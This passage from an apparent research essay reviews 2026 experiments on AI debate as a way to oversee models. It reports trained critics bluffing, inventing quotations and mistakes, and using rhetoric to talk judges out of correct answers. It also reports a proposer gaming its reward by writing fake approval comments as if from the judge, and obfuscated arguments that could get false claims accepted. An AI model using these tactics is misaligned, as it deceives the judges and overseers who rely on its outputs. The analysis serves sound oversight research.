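This also weakens the claim that instability harms only usefulness, not safety. A prover gains little from an unstable argument left as it is. Replacing each step with a vote is meant to reduce false rejections, but if the prover supplies evidence that only looks independent, the vote can favour a false step and the protocol can again accept false claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that safety then depends on knowing that the evidence is independent.

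### A first attempt at training

The theorem describes what happens once both debaters play well. Buhl and colleagues, who wrote their safety argument with this protocol in mind, likewise begin with the claim that training has come close to an equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to get close to one with real language models and didn't succeed.

The experiments used questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test about passages often several thousand words long. The prover claimed that one answer was correct and split this claim into subclaims. Both debaters started as copies of the same small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 billion and 8 billion in two others. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of the human judge. They checked each final subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

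Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch. This follows the theory, in which the estimator should have time to find a good reply before the prover changes again. But they trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on the subclaims, rather than to increase its reward in the debate. For this they used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the right answer (0 or 1).

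The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The larger models did little better, as their Brier scores kept fluctuating and the provers' rewards stayed near zero. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't properly represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the second had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. A prover can't learn to exploit errors in the estimates if its subclaims don't bear on the answer.

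Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what gradient-based training can learn, and that the failures aren't just a matter of scale. I don't think the experiment can establish this. In a run of at most 100 rounds, a prover that trains every fifth round gets no more than 20 updates, which may be too few to learn much under any rules. Their abstract says that the debaters converged to degenerate strategies, but if the prover barely changed from its starting point, it didn't converge. Guan and Hou list the small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and they say that the results don't refute the protocol.

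The experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computing time, which left out the long chains of dependent subclaims where obfuscated arguments arise. They didn't plant hidden flaws or measure whether the prover was hiding any. They propose doing so only after several earlier steps, including getting reliable verdicts on the final subclaims and training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate.

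## Do trained critics talk judges out of correct answers?

Guan and Hou's debaters changed little during training. In other experiments from 2026, debaters learned to win, and some critics (the usual name for objectors in these experiments) won by talking the judge out of correct answers. These debates were simpler than prover-estimator debate because the debaters argued about whole solutions instead of splitting them into subclaims.

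### Calling a correct solution incomplete

One team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter language model, to play both proposer and critic in debates about the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or a fixed copy of the Qwen model. In the short version of the debate, the proposer spoke once and then the critic spoke once. The long version added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

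The team also trained one proposer with a judge but no critic, and another with the reference answers as its reward. With the weak judge, training with debate made the proposer more accurate on unseen problems than training with the judge alone, but less accurate than training with the reference answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods differed little.

Meanwhile, the Llama judge's verdicts in the long version became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to use harsh, emotional language to call solutions incomplete or short of a full proof. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution looked correct and attacked it only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but the change was slower and smaller.

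"This isn't a complete proof" is close to a complexity objection, because it names no wrong step and applies to any solution that leaves something out. It may be true even of a solution the researchers scored as correct, because they scored solutions by their final answers, which can be right without a full proof. The critic could therefore win by getting the judge to apply a stricter standard than the researchers did. The researchers thought different instructions for the judge might help.

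The team blamed the rules, which let the critic speak last and always rewarded it for a rejection, whether or not its criticism was honest. It suggested either a large penalty for any criticism that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. The penalty should work against an invented arithmetic mistake, which the proposer can expose by redoing the sum, but the proposer can fully answer "this isn't a complete proof" only by giving a complete proof. The team did not know whether such changes would make the debate robust or just lead to subtler tricks.

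These results come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems. They think the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning to reason within that limit.

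### Keeping the critic short

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harder problems and stronger models. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash as both proposer and critic, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, and it gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

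| Source of the proposer's reward | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the first and last rows, or about 45%.

Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments approving its own answer, written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters because developers without reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

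These benefits depended on capping the critic's visible output at 50, 100 or 150 words, although its private reasoning could be any length. In early runs without the cap, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

Even with the cap, the critic learned to object to almost everything. In most runs, it was told to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end. Another version of the instructions told it never to suggest that a solution was correct. If it found no mistake, it was to assume that it might have missed one and direct the judge to the part that most needed attention. After training, critics behaved the same way under both sets of instructions. They pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but they also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had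 to be real or could be complex. Critics sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts with these quibbles, but rarely a majority.

In one debate, the proposer correctly found that *x* must be 64 or 1/4. The critic objected that the solution had not proved these were the only possible values. The judge rechecked the algebra, saw that the problem reduced to a quadratic equation with exactly two roots, and dismissed the objection. Much the same objection had persuaded the judges in the MATH experiment, but it failed here because the judge could check the whole solution.

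When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic mainly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge, for whom a reply made no difference.

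Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guesses. It fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. But the coefficient combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many correct solutions the judge rejected.

Kenton and colleagues say they partly intended the critic's advantage. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, so that the proposer has to write a solution convincing enough to survive. They are less happy with how the critic argued, which included bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic" flaws. They also worry that the cap prevents some sound criticism.

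Rewarding critics for honesty would help, but it proved difficult even with the reference answers available. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have been too resistant to changing them.

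### Critics who are free to agree

Critics behave differently when they don't gain from every rejection. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested critics that had no debate training and could agree with the proposer. The study extends their earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* from programming and logic to mathematics.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions because the format of a debate can change which way the judge leans. A judge who hears only the proposer tends to agree with it. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them will be right 60.8% of the time without checking anything. Their measure, macro-F1, scores the judge on each group and averages the two scores, so the same judge would get 0.378 out of 1.

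A reader objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because a judge who guesses in a balanced way scores higher than one who guesses mostly "correct". The researchers replied with another measure, Youden's J:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

Any judge who guesses gets a J of 0 on average, even if it favors one verdict. In the 1,000-step example, J is at most 0.05 because the two error rates add up to at least 95%.

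Elasky and colleagues published changes in balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions. Doubling these gives the change in J. The table compares debate with a proposer arguing alone:

| Subject | Debaters / judge | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in J (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | +28.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | +26.2 |
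| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | +28.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 | +12.6 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 | +11.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +4.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −1.4 |

The first five improvements are statistically significant and the last three changes are not.

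For the larger Qwen models on code, where 73.7% of the solutions were correct, accuracy rose by 7.6 points and J by 28.6, so the false acceptance rate must have fallen by about 28 points while the false rejection rate hardly changed. The earlier paper's drop in false acceptances, 7.3 to 10.0 points, looks smaller because its figures seem to be shares of all solutions rather than of the incorrect ones.

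False rejections probably stayed low because these critics seldom invented flaws. When they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions.

The judges were not much of a safeguard, though. The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. For the gpt-oss pair, recall fell from 90% to 56%. Part of the drop is probably due to difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are largely "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

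Their transcripts support this for the weaker judges. In a sample of its correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution itself 67–82% of the time when only the proposer spoke, but only 16–31% of the time when a critic was also present. A judge that defers to the critic like this will also reject correct solutions if training teaches the critic to object to everything.

The same reader thought this was closer to a grader with extra help than to an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate isn't adversarial and want to find out how it holds up in training. In the scheme they propose, the debaters gain or lose points when they disagree. When they agree, they get no points if they are right and a penalty if they are wrong, so a critic would lose nothing by accepting a correct solution.

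### Choosing the most damaging critique

Arcadia Alignment's experiment tested whether critics need to be good at winning. The group imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting among them. It generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. It could then calculate what would happen if the proposer used the best of ten solutions, or if the critic used the most damaging of ten critiques. The instructions forbade critics to concede.

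On programming problems, choosing the solutions that did best with the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Choosing the most damaging critiques made the contest more adversarial but did not measurably improve results on average. Arcadia Alignment considers this inconclusive because its estimates become noisier as the selection gets stronger.

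A follow-up analysis suggests that the benefit came mainly from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, which made the proposer much more accurate. Picking the most damaging critique usually added little. Any single critique may mislead the judge, but averaging cancels out some of these errors.

One of the programming problems shows how unreliable a single critique can be. The program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a certain kind of tree. The simplest useful test has three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The program's formula gives 6, so the program is wrong.

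One critique calculated 6 as well and concluded that the formula worked in this case. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A second critique calculated 4 and called the program wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The program does fail the test, but the critique's answer of 4 was also wrong. The judge had to reply with a single word, so it had no room to check the sum. A critic that made an equally confident error about a correct program might also have persuaded the judge.

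Kenton and colleagues found fixed critics, which don't train, less useful. In their preliminary runs, these critics did no better than having no critic. This may be because selection can only choose among solutions the model already writes, while a model in training can learn over thousands of problems what a fixed critic misses.

### Persuasion on problems the judge could check

The problems in all four experiments were short, and the judges often had enough information to settle them. When training began, the Qwen judge in the MATH experiment could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly. It later rejected correct solutions because the critic had become more persuasive, and a judge that ignored the rhetoric could have avoided many of those mistakes.

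That is a different problem from the one in the 1,000-step example, where even a perfectly careful judge can't tell the flawed argument from the correct one. Better judges might reject the unfounded objections in these experiments and still be unable to tell such arguments apart. To test the symmetry objection directly, researchers would need to plant flaws in long arguments that neither debater could find, and compare the verdicts with those on correct arguments of the same length and form.

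### Why a harsh judge can still train a good proposer

In the MATH experiment, the proposer kept improving while the judge was rejecting more of its correct solutions. This is possible because training rewarded each solution according to how far its score was above or below the average of the model's eight attempts at the same problem.

Suppose that half of the attempts are correct, and that the critic becomes much harsher during training:

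| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the judge accepts a correct solution | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that the judge accepts an incorrect solution | 40% | 5% |
| Average score of a correct solution, relative to all attempts | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| Average score of an incorrect solution, relative to all attempts | −0.25 | −0.125 |

The false rejection rate has risen from 10% to 70%, but correct solutions still score higher than incorrect ones. The gap between their scores, J, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, so training pushes the proposer in the right direction but half as strongly.

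One of Kenton and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. They told critics to mislead a weakened judge, and the critics kept inventing arithmetic mistakes throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with ordinary critics.

The same errors matter much more when people act on the verdicts. Suppose a company uses this judge to decide which of 100 answers to use, 60 of which are correct. Before the critic becomes harsh, the judge accepts 54 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. Afterwards it accepts 18 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. The accepted answers are more reliable, but the company rejects 42 correct answers instead of 6. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

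Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only the proposer's first answer after training, so the critic and the judge's verdict are no longer needed. They also mention running full debates while a system is in use, to catch bad behaviour, and suggest training the models for debate first. The critic would then still object to everything, and each false rejection would block something useful. Buhl and colleagues' strict rule for research papers would have the same weakness.

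Enough false rejections can also damage training. If the critic wins almost every debate, correct and incorrect solutions earn nearly the same reward, so the proposer has little to learn from. This could explain why accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues did not cap the critic's output.

Training can even favor wrong answers if objections work better against correct answers than against wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts a long correct solution 30% of the time and a short false one 40% of the time. The proposer will then learn to give the short false one. Complaints that something is missing could easily produce this result, because a long argument gives the critic more to call unproven. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing how often judges reject correct solutions of different lengths.

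With the 1,000-step argument, the limit on J means a correct argument would score at most 0.05 more on average than an obfuscated one, where a win scores 1. Training would therefore be slow even if rhetoric never swayed the judge.
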